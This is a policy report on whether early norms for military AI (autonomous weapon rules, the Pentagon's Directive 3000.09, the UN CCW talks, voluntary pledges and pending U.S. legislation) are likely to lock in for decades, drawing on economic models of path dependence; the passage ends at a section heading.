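# Why early norms for military AI may last for decades

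## What would it mean for a military AI norm to be locked in?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets, steer drones and, in some weapons, choose what to hit. Governments, militaries and the companies that supply them are now deciding which of these uses are acceptable and how much of the decision a person must make. One argument is that these choices will last for decades, because states will build weapons, command structures, contracts and law around them.

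A norm is a shared standard, written or unwritten, of what conduct is acceptable for a given kind of actor. A restrictive norm forbids a practice. Under a permissive norm, the practice counts as acceptable, so an army can adopt it without having to justify doing so. Either kind could last, but permissive norms are easy to overlook because often nobody announces them.

### Treaties, pledges, policies and habits

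Military AI norms take four forms, which differ mostly in who can undo them.

A treaty rule binds the states that join, and changing it takes their agreement. The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a new rule there. States can also create unwritten law, called customary international law, by generally following a practice and accepting it as legally required.

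A political pledge, such as the United States' 2023 declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, has no legal force. Other governments have issued similar texts. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, mapped thirteen such initiatives and warned of "norm signalling", where a state professes a norm for its reputation without changing its behaviour.

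An internal policy binds only the organisation that issues it. The best-known example is Directive 3000.09, the autonomous weapons policy that the United States Department of Defense (which the present administration calls the Department of War) issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023. The department's staff must follow the directive, but its leaders can rewrite it. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic pointed out that the 2023 version does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone warfare abroad.

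A norm can also exist as accepted practice, without any document. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, calls these social norms, meaning understandings of what is appropriate that states often leave implicit. Her oldest example is air defence. From the 1960s on, engineers automated these systems because low-flying anti-ship missiles left human crews too little time to react. The American Phalanx gun, in service since the late 1970s, can track and target automatically, and by one estimate 89 states now operate air defence systems of some type. This automation became normal as more states adopted it, without the approval of any treaty conference.

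### Who picks the target

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve or reject. A rule may cover one but not the other. The Pentagon's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets to a headquarters can fall outside the policy even if most strikes begin with the software's recommendations.

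People in this field also distinguish weapons by the human's role. A person "in the loop" must approve each attack before it happens, while a person "on the loop" can only stop attacks that the machine would otherwise carry out. The Pentagon's categories are roughly similar. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, whereas an operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets but lets the operator break off the engagement.

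Under the Department of Defense definitions, a weapon remains semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is not a specific target group, so the same munition is semi-autonomous when sent against that formation and autonomous when sent to find any tank of that model. Despite these detailed definitions, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap.

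The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" don't measure how much the human can do. In the air defence systems that Bode studied, operators in either role often have a couple of seconds to decide.

### Two standards and one drone

The diplomatic dispute over human involvement is largely about two phrases. "Meaningful human control", the standard favoured by the Red Cross, campaigners and many states, means that people must understand, direct and be able to stop a use of force. "Appropriate levels of human judgment", the looser American standard, has been in Pentagon policy since 2012 and does not require a person to approve each attack.

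Suppose an operator sends out an armed drone to look for armoured vehicles, and enemy jamming cuts the radio link. The drone flies on, its software classifies a vehicle as a tank, and the drone attacks it without any person having chosen that vehicle.

The attack does not meet the standard of meaningful human control, even though someone approved the launch. The operator did not direct force at this target and, with the link down, could not have stopped the attack.

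Under the American standard, the answer depends on how the Pentagon classified and reviewed the drone. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. This was a condition for avoiding special review, not a ban on the drone in the example. A service that wanted a drone able to select and attack targets without an operator could submit it as an autonomous weapon, and three senior officials could approve it, once before formal development and again before fielding.

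The 2023 text no longer contains the lost-link sentence. It requires the same kind of senior review for weapons with an autonomous mode, except for some mostly defensive uses. The reviewers must verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate levels of human judgment and that the weapon finishes its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. A defender of the policy would say the commander exercised that judgment at launch, by choosing the area, the duration and the type of target. If the reviewers accept that, the drone's attack is within policy. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

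So one standard rules out the attack, while the other would allow it with approval. Officials sometimes confuse the two. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, by the news outlet NOTUS, a Defense Department official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive's 2023 text contains no such requirement, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no operator input after activation.

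### The phrase stayed and the rule moved

Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) reviewed the new version clause by clause and found the central phrase about human judgment unchanged. He thought changing it would have been very significant because American diplomats had built their position at the UN around it. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme, called the update "a clarification, not a major change".

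A fair amount of the text around the phrase did change, though. The 2012 version required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while the 2023 version required them to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre reads as a softer demand. The 2012 version let supervised autonomous weapons defend a base or ship without senior review only if people were on site and could shut the weapon down by hand. The 2023 version dropped that condition, so, as Scharre notes, the Pentagon could now put a system like Aegis, the Navy's air defence system, on an uncrewed vessel to defend it without special approval. Other edits made the rules stricter. The 2023 version added a geographic limit to the existing time limit and required a new review when engineers substantially change an approved weapon.

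The phrase about human judgment stayed the same throughout, probably partly because it commits the Pentagon to so little. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the new directive for missing the chance to clear up ambiguities in the old one, and the Arms Control Association observed that the Pentagon had again left "appropriate levels of human judgment" unexplained. Anyone who judged the durability of American policy by this wording would see a decade of stability and miss the wider permission for uncrewed defence.

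### Surviving, holding up, being stuck

"The norm lasted" can describe three quite different situations.

A norm may merely survive, perhaps because nobody has had much reason to break it. The judgment phrase is at least this durable.

A norm is robust if people keep following it when breaking it would benefit them, or when others break it. If an army forbids its drones to choose targets, the ban is little evidence of robustness until the army is losing drones to jamming and the enemy's drones are choosing their own targets. If its commanders still refuse to let drones choose, the norm is robust. It isn't necessarily locked in, because the commanders may be free to abandon it but keep it because they believe in it.

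A military AI norm is locked in when it stays in place even though many actors would choose differently if they were starting afresh. Lock-in is the strong form of path dependence, the process by which earlier choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. It is difficult to demonstrate because it requires evidence that the norm has persisted and some sign that actors would drop it if doing so were easy.

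Most of the literature on how norms develop does not cover lock-in, which concerns what happens to a norm once states have stopped wanting it. Sweijs and Romansky use the standard account, from the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, which explains how states come to want a norm in the first place. In this account, a norm emerges through advocates, spreads in a cascade once enough important actors accept it, and finally becomes part of the actors' own values, interests and behaviour.

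Permissive norms can also lock in, perhaps more easily than bans. A ban lasts only if its parties keep complying, which usually has to be checked, while a permission lasts as long as nobody objects effectively. It is also hard to weaken a permission by disobeying it, since a state that declines to use an allowed weapon breaks no rule. Widespread use of a weapon also makes it harder to prohibit under customary law, because custom requires general practice and the general practice would be to use the weapon. If states come to treat the drone in the example as ordinary, a government that later wants it banned will have to persuade the forces that already depend on it.

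### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the case for early norms lasting goes like this:

1. Important choices about military AI are still open.
2. Making a choice now raises the cost of choosing differently later.
3. The forces that preserve a choice outweigh the forces that overturn it.
4. So early choices will shape military conduct for decades.

Sweijs and Romansky defend a milder version of this claim when they urge governments to lay the normative foundations now. One can accept their advice without accepting that early norms will last for decades, which is a stronger claim and requires all three premises.

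American events in 2026 show that important choices remain open. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it. In June President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that such a short schedule left enough time to analyse the risks to American troops, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise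 autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

Evidence that practice had already decided the matter, so that new texts only ratify it, would count against this premise. Bode offers some, arguing that decades of designing and using automated weapons have already shaped what states regard as enough human control. If she is right, part of the opportunity to shape these norms had passed before most of the present negotiators arrived.

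The premise that reversal gets harder over time is plausible wherever a choice gets built into something. A small legal example is a provision reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, which would have the defense secretary notify Congress of any waiver under the directive "or any successor directive". Its drafters assumed that the review process would outlive the current document, and they attached a new duty to it. Easy reversals would be evidence against the premise, such as a force adding or removing a human approval step in a software update, with no new radios, operators or training. The Pentagon has asked for some of this flexibility. Its 2023 directive requires reviewers to see proof, before a weapon is fielded, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Reversal may also be harder in one direction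 than the other. Letting a radio-controlled drone pick its own targets could be mostly a matter of code, while restoring human control in a force without enough operators or secure links would take years. In that case the premise would hold better for permissive choices than for restrictive ones.

The argument then depends on whether the forces that preserve early norms are stronger than those that disrupt them, and the American record gives some reason to doubt that they are. The June memorandum rescinded and replaced National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's framework for AI in national security, which had lasted less than two years. The events that best show the choices are still open also show how little the previous choices bound anyone. A defender can fairly reply that memoranda are the easiest norms to change and that lock-in happens in equipment and organisations,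 but this concedes that early written policy may not be what lasts. The premise would be seriously weakened if norms with heavy investment behind them regularly gave way to a new government, a new weapon or a war. It would be supported by cases where governments tried to reverse a practice they disliked and found that they could not afford to.

Even if all three premises are true, it does not follow that early norms will last for decades. The forces that preserve them have to stay strong for that long, and they have to preserve what armies do. A norm whose text survives while armies do something else might persist in a legal sense, but it would still be a counterexample to the conclusion.

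### A working test

By this report's own test, a military AI norm is a candidate for lock-in if it is still the default in practice after 20 years, a change of government and a major war. After 20 years, most of the people who chose the norm and much of their equipment will be gone. A change of government removes the norm's sponsors. A major war makes it advantageous to break a restrictive norm and exposes the failures of a permissive one. For an international norm, the change of government and the war should involve states whose conduct matters to the norm.

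National Security Memorandum 25 did not survive the first change of government. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" had survived several by the time of the 2026 order, but it will not be 20 years old until November 2032. Even then, its survival would not by itself meet the test, which concerns practice.

Automated air defence does pass, having been in service for more than 40 years under many governments. Bode traces problems of human-machine interaction in the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and in two friendly-fire cases during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. States kept the systems despite these incidents. But most of those states would very likely choose automated air defence again, because missiles still move faster than people can react. That makes it a durable permissive norm, but perhaps not a locked-in one. Confirming lock-in would require evidence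 that governments or commanders wanted a different rule, tried to get it, and gave up because the change would be too expensive or disruptive.

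## What rules for military AI are being set now, and by whom?

No written rule on military AI is old enough to show whether it will last 20 years, but we can already ask who made each one, whom it binds and who could undo it. Broadly, the texts that the most governments support have no legal force, while the most detailed binding rules come from within a single government, which can rewrite them.

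### The Geneva compromise

Supporters of a treaty wanted the CCW's Seventh Review Conference to open negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons, but the conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without doing so. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that the parties instead told their Group of Governmental Experts, the forum where they discuss these weapons, to develop an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. The parties have not decided whether this will be a binding protocol to the convention or a non-binding framework. The experts will recommend one once they have a text.

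The United States argued for voluntary norms and had sought a five-year process leading to a non-binding text. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that international humanitarian law, the existing law on conduct in war, already governs autonomous weapons. It also cited its 2024 working paper, which called for the experts to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

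Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol. Most participating governments agreed with them that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That would be about three-quarters of the parties if all 98 belong to the convention, but some of the states open to negotiating might not sign the resulting instrument.

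Several other military powers had already taken positions between these camps. China has said it would accept a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which its 2022 working paper defined by five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it learns on its own in ways that exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a ban would restrict China very little. In the same year, France, Germany and five other European states proposed outlawing weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulating the rest. Britain held that existing law was enough, but said it opposed weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement".

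Because the CCW works by consensus, 98 states cannot outvote one. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the watered-down result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. That explanation is correct but incomplete, because the treaty's supporters had a veto too. They could have blocked a mandate for a purely voluntary text, just as the United States and Russia could block one for a treaty. Both camps could let through a mandate that did not specify the text's legal force. The consensus rule will still apply when the two years are up, and states will then have a draft to object to.

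Even a binding CCW protocol would apply only to the states that consent to it, so the United States or Russia could allow one to pass and never join. They still resist one, which suggests they expect a protocol to put some pressure on states outside it, perhaps through allies who join or through the gradual development of customary law.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots complained that the decision delays prohibitions on autonomous weapons aimed at people. Thöni is right that the experts' task has advanced. Under their previous mandate, which ran to 2026, they were to formulate "elements of an instrument", and now they are to write the instrument. But both mandates leave the instrument's legal nature open, so three years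 of talks produced no progress on the question that divides the parties.

In the meantime, the parties have the eleven guiding principles they endorsed in 2019, including that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not legally binding and do not prohibit any particular weapon.

For at least two more years, the CCW will have no rule written for autonomous weapons, although states that field them must still obey the general laws of war. The lack of a specific rule works as a permissive norm, which the United States and Russia did not need the conference to adopt because it applies by default.

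The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions on weapons are not binding. It passed one on autonomous weapons each year from 2023 to 2025. In December 2024 the vote was 166 to 3, with the United States in favour. A year later it was 164 to 6, and the United States, which had changed presidents in between, voted against.

### The voluntary track

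The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, at a summit in The Hague. *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (Kahn, 2024) reports that 31 countries had endorsed it by that November and 49 by January 2024. The endorsers included close American allies, but also Singapore and Malawi.

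The declaration is much broader than anything under discussion at the CCW. It applies to every military use of AI, including software for intelligence, planning and logistics, so it covers decision-support systems that a rule on autonomous weapons would not. Rules for civilian AI don't cover those systems either. The European Union's AI Act excludes military systems, and Kahn notes that the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, covered only commercial uses.

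A revision during the text's first year consolidated its twelve principles into ten. The original commitments included auditable methods, steps to reduce bias, and systems with explicit and well-defined functions. The revision added a warning about automation bias (people's tendency to trust machines too much) and a passage on using AI to protect civilians. It dropped the provision on nuclear weapons decisions.

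Kahn regards the declaration as a confidence-building measure, an arrangement by which states share information so that rivals are less likely to misread them. In Kahn's view, such measures accumulate into norms, as the Washington–Moscow hotline, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the 1975 requirement to announce major troop movements did during the Cold War. The comparison seems a bit generous. The Soviet Union rejected another of Kahn's examples, President Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal. Neighbours could also notice when a state failed to announce a large exercise, whereas it is much harder for outsiders to see whether an army's targeting software has auditable methods. Kahn accepts part of this difficulty, and writes that the endorsing states still had to find a way to measure progress on the principles.

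The Hague meeting was also the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each summit has produced its own voluntary text, separate from the American declaration.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing at the summit | Major powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Russia |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | China, Russia |
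| A Coruña, February 2026 | A set of 20 principles | 35 | United States, China, Russia |

Kahn says that the first text mainly urged governments to acknowledge the military importance of AI and the need for safety and ethical standards, without substantial new measures. China signed it but not the next two, which were more detailed. The United States endorsed the first two under President Biden and declined the third under President Trump. About 50 of the roughly 85 governments at A Coruña left without signing.

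Endorsement would have placed no legal obligation on the states that stayed away. Some may have objected to particular wording, or seen little point in restraints that Washington and Beijing would not accept. Either way, their absence is poor evidence that early pledges become entrenched over time. The strongest counterargument is that signatures measure diplomatic mood, and that an army could keep following the principles after its government stopped endorsing them. That may be true, but the pledge would then explain little of the army's conduct.

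### Who decides on a nuclear launch

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most notable agreement between the two leading AI powers on a limit to military AI, but it is a very weak commitment. It was a statement made at a meeting, with no inspections or procedures attached, and Russia was not involved.

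Kahn had pointed out ten months earlier that the principle was already in the Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of American nuclear policy, and that the United States, France and Britain had implicitly established it in practice. Kahn therefore thought that a separate commitment among the nuclear powers could be "an easy win". The two rivals may have been able to agree on it mainly because neither leader was giving up anything his generals were known to want.

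Since Lima, members of Congress have tried to strengthen the American half of the pledge through legislation. The defence law of December 2024 included a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. That statement does not prohibit anything, but in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed an outright ban. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text would bar the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Ed Markey and three House members from both parties had sought a similar ban in 2023.

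The prohibition would still allow AI to shape a launch decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill on 2 June to ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons, but the committee did not include that ban. Software could therefore classify a radar track as an incoming missile, recommend targets for a response and present both to the president, who would have a few minutes to choose. The prohibition would not apply to that software because a person would make the final decision. The rules for conventional war have the same gap between weapons and decision-support systems.

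A statute could outlast the president who signed it, but it would bind only the United States and would not oblige China to keep to what the two leaders said in Lima.

### How a weapon gets through Directive 3000.09

The main rule in the U.S. military is still Directive 3000.09. Pentagon personnel have to follow it, which makes it firmer than any of the international pledges.

A military service that wants an autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories goes first to the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before formal development begins, these officials judge the design and check that the concept has passed a preliminary legal review.

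After engineers build and test the weapon, the service seeks a second approval before any unit fields it. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief for this review. This time the officials look at evidence, including test results, the operators' controls, and the training and procedures for the weapon.

These reviewers all work for the department that wants the weapon. That is normal for military procurement, and they may well know more about the risks than anyone outside the department. But until recently, the directive did not require anyone to tell Congress if the deputy secretary waived the review.

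Congress changed this in the defence law for fiscal 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to report waivers under the directive to the congressional defence committees, with a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it should last. Legislators don't get a veto, but the reports would let them see whether waivers were becoming routine.

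LawAI, a legal research group, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the same law, many of which are meant to speed up adoption. Others set up governance but leave most of the rules to be written later. One creates a steering committee of senior officials to write policy on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (systems that could match people across most intellectual work). Another requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses.

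The directive itself is less settled than its long life suggests, since the president's June memorandum ordered an update and yearly reviews after that.

### The Senate committee's version

In the same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to write some of these rules into law. It finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, and its Republican chairman, Senator Roger Wicker, reported the bill to the full U.S. Senate five days later as *S. 4784* (2026). The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) indicates that the dispute over Anthropic's contract terms was part of the background.

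That headline oversells the bill, which promotes military AI as well as regulating it. The committee's text largely follows a proposal by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable". The same sentence also requires "continuous and rigorous human oversight". The Arms Control Association reads the committee's version as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. The bill's support for the technology makes it easier to understand why Republicans accepted the language into the base text.

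The committee would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The second phrase also appears in the title of U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), and the committee incorporated substantial parts of that bill. Kelly's definition of an autonomous weapon system follows the Pentagon's almost word for word.

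Two vague phrases are not obviously better than one. The more useful part of the committee's text is a list of things that a system must have. As the Arms Control Association sets them out, they include:

- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data for them to follow what the system is doing;
- a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

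An inspector could check for each of these. If an autonomous drone hits an ambulance, investigators could use a record of its targeting logic to examine why the software classified the vehicle as it did. Without that record, they would have only the wreckage and perhaps some video. The committee would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so that one unit's experience could inform another's training.

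How much these requirements would restrict depends on how lawyers read them. On a strict reading, the drone that loses its radio link and attacks a vehicle no person selected breaks the rule, because nobody could supervise or stop it at the moment of attack. On a looser reading, the law requires only that the system "allow for" supervision and "include" a means of termination, and the drone did both until the enemy jammed it. A Pentagon lawyer would have a reasonable case for the looser reading, especially given the instruction to maximise autonomy. Congress could have closed this gap with a sentence on lost communications like the one in the 2012 directive.

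The bill also bans some uses outright. Besides the ban on nuclear launch decisions, Bloomberg Law reported bans on applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" and on using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The nuclear ban is clear, but the strictness of the lethal-force ban depends on how that undefined phrase is interpreted. The Arms Control Association found the committee's text on surveillance less specific than the other Democratic proposals.

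The bill would turn the directive's review process into law, add criteria for testing, and make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The administration's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. With less money and a larger job, the office would probably test fewer systems, or test them less thoroughly, even though the written legal standard would be the same.

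The Coons–Reed bill would make American policy harder to undo by adding a permanent section to title 10 of the United States Code, the body of law on the armed forces. Officials could loosen parts of the directive themselves, as they did in 2023, but they would need Congress to loosen the bill's requirements for termination and record-keeping. The bill's instruction to use as much autonomy as practicable would have the same protection, so a later administration that wanted to slow down would also need Congress to change the law.

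### The December text

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two chambers' defence bills. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate text used in the comparison was still a committee draft. That draft was a long way from law, because the two chambers have to agree on identical wording before a bill can go to the president.

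The later House text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. Its procurement and research titles list a section on standards for autonomous weapons that defend against small drones, one on operational autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, and one requesting a plan on drone-centred reconnaissance units, but none on human judgment. These headings fit the pattern of Congress encouraging autonomy through particular programmes.

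It is not established whether the final bill includes the Senate committee's rules on human judgment, so they should not yet be cited as American law. The first two titles do not contain them, but the Coons–Reed language amends acquisition law, which annual defense bills usually cover in a later title. The committee approved the rules in June, but negotiators may have cut them since. If the rules survived and the bill becomes law, a defense secretary who wants to field weapons without a means of termination will need a vote in Congress. If negotiators dropped them, the requirement for human judgment will still depend mainly on a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

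## Why would an early choice outlast the reasons for it?

The rules that diplomats and legislators are now writing reflect the politics of 2026, which will change. A rule will outlast those politics only if something keeps making it the easier choice. Economists explain this most precisely with the idea of increasing returns, which means that an option becomes more beneficial as more people adopt it.

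### Arthur's buyers

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the best available, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge it. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), already describes the mechanics. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old equipment wears out. Each chooses the option that offers the highest return at that moment and keeps it. Half the buyers initially prefer A and half prefer B, but each buyer also gains more from an option the more often earlier buyers have chosen it.

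Suppose the buyers are armed forces choosing between two drone control systems, with these invented payoffs:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Militaries that prefer A | 3 + 0.5 for each earlier adopter of A | 0.5 for each earlier adopter of B |
| Militaries that prefer B | 0.5 for each earlier adopter of A | 3 + 0.5 for each earlier adopter of B |

When A is four adopters ahead, a military that prefers B still buys B, because A's lead is worth 2 units and the military's preference for B is worth 3. It is indifferent when A leads by six, and buys A when the lead is larger. Militaries that prefer A also buy A, so from then on every purchase widens the lead and no one buys B again.

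If the two groups are equally common and have equally strong preferences, A and B are equally likely to win, and even an observer who knew every military's preferences could not predict the winner. On average, it takes 49 purchases for one system to get seven ahead and win. If the initial preference were worth 1 unit instead of 3, one system would win after an average of nine purchases.

After that, the cost of reversing the result keeps growing. When A leads by seven, a subsidy of just over half a unit would persuade the next military that prefers B to buy it. After 40 more sales of A, the subsidy would have to exceed 20 units. Each buyer along the way chose the option with the highest payoff at the time.

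Arthur thought the most common real case was simpler than any of his models. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, the conditions change, and by then the users and the surrounding equipment have adapted to it. One of his examples is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged it in 1873 to keep typing bars from jamming, and modern keyboards still use the layout even though they have no typing bars.

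Lock-in is not automatic, though. If the gains from wider adoption level off, two systems can share a market indefinitely. If an option gets worse as more buyers choose it, they spread out across several. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Enemy countermeasures could have the same effect on weapons. If most armies rely on one type of drone, their enemies will learn to jam it, and the next buyer has a reason to choose something else. An army also gains from sharing a system with its allies but not with its enemies, so a separate standard for each alliance is more likely than a single one for the world.

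### Why politics is stickier than a market

Arthur named four sources of increasing returns. Pierson (2000) argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that political institutions have all four, so a model about machines can apply to rules. Each source works only under certain conditions.

Set-up costs give a force a reason to keep an existing rule when the investment would be useless under a different one. A force that has built a review office and training courses around human approval of targets can apply that rule to its next weapon at little extra cost. But if the same office could administer a looser rule just as easily, the money spent on it is no reason to keep the stricter one.

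Learning has a similar effect. Staff who have followed a procedure for ten years are good at it, but they would be beginners at a new one. The old procedure keeps this advantage only while what they learned remains useful, and a change in the enemy's tactics can make it worthless.

Coordination effects are probably strongest among forces that fight together, because allies with different rules on who approves a target will struggle to share a targeting network. These effects are probably weak for anything a military does alone.

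The last source is adaptive expectations, which lead people to choose the option they expect to win. Firms that expect a treaty on autonomous weapons will design for one, which makes a treaty more likely, and the opposite happens when firms expect no treaty. These expectations can also reverse quickly, since they may be based on little more than what firms think others expect.

Pierson argued that politics is harder to reverse than commerce. People cannot opt out of a law they dislike the way a customer can leave a bad shop. A firm can learn from prices that it is failing, but a government may not know for years whether a policy works, or which part of it is at fault. Switching also hurts politicians now, while the benefits come later and go to someone else. David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined in 1981 to spend political capital on the long-term finances of Social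 Security because they were "some other guy's problem". And politicians often make rules hard to change on purpose, to constrain rivals who may soon hold office. The Coons–Reed bill would have that effect.

The evidence he cited is less dramatic than the theory. The political scientist Theda Skocpol tracked American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population, or half that for single-sex groups. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that line for at least five decades. That is impressive, but about half of the country's most successful organisations did not stay that large for 50 years.

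Two economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, objected that avoidable, harmful lock-in is rare, because investors who see that an option will be better in the long run will pay to get it started. Pierson replied that politics has no equivalent of those investors and little of the competition that drives bad firms out of business. A badly designed pension scheme, for example, can survive for generations. But he made an exception for international relations, where he accepted that models of competition may be useful. An army with a badly designed targeting system may lose to one with a better system. His argument therefore applies better to the ministries, legislatures and conferences that write rules for military AI than to the battlefield.

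### Three red balls

Pierson used a Pólya urn to show why timing matters. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The chance of adding a red ball always equals the current share of red, so at any point, the expected final share of red is the same as its current share.

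At the start, the expected final share of red is 50%. If the first three additions are all red, which happens one time in four, the urn holds four red balls and one black, and the expected final share rises to 80%. Now suppose that the first 100 additions split evenly, leaving 51 balls of each colour, and the next three are all red. The urn then holds 54 red balls out of 105, and the expected final share is about 51.4%. If the urn grows very large, red has a 94% chance of ending in the majority after the early run, against about 62% after the late one.

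How useful it is to settle norms for military AI early therefore depends on how many precedents already exist. There may be few for software that uses recent AI models to recommend targets. For weapons that engage incoming missiles automatically, Bode traces the history back to the 1960s, so one more policy document would probably change practice very little.

Buyers in Arthur's market converge on a single system, whereas the urn can settle at almost any mixture. Pierson thought that processes with only two possible end states probably resembled social life more closely.

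### Power, reversal and shocks

Some states' choices matter more than others', but every buyer in Arthur's model and every ball in the urn counts the same. If a purchase by the United States benefited later buyers as much as ten ordinary purchases, its choice of A would put A past the threshold before anyone else had bought anything. Arthur also assumed that both technologies were open to everyone and that nobody could manipulate the choice, but governments subsidise weapons exports, refuse to sell to some buyers and pressure their allies. Pierson treated power as a separate source of path dependence, because those who hold authority can use it to rewrite the rules and gain more. Sweijs and Romansky likewise note that powerful actors' norms get more chances to spread.

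The models also leave out deliberate reversal. Arthur's buyers never reconsider their choices, and no balls are removed from the urn. But a government can order everyone to switch at once, as Britain did when it adopted metric units. Pierson considered that an easy case because the difficulty was mainly in getting people to change at the same time, and switching cost fairly little. He doubted that governments would often manage it when switching is expensive. This suggests that a shared labelling standard for military software would be easy to replace by decree, while a force organised around fully autonomous drones would not be.

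The models also assume that payoffs stay constant, but a war can change them within weeks. Pierson allowed for change, which in his account comes when new conditions disrupt or overwhelm whatever was reproducing the old pattern. The effect of a shock therefore depends on what was sustaining the norm. The break-up of an alliance would threaten a norm that rests on coordination among allies, but it might not affect one that rests on a single army's habits.

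Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticised some recent scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe for including the feedback that makes things worse but not the resistance that would slow it down. The argument that early military norms will last for decades can make the same mistake if it lists only what entrenches a choice and omits what weakens it.

### Long calm, then a sudden switch

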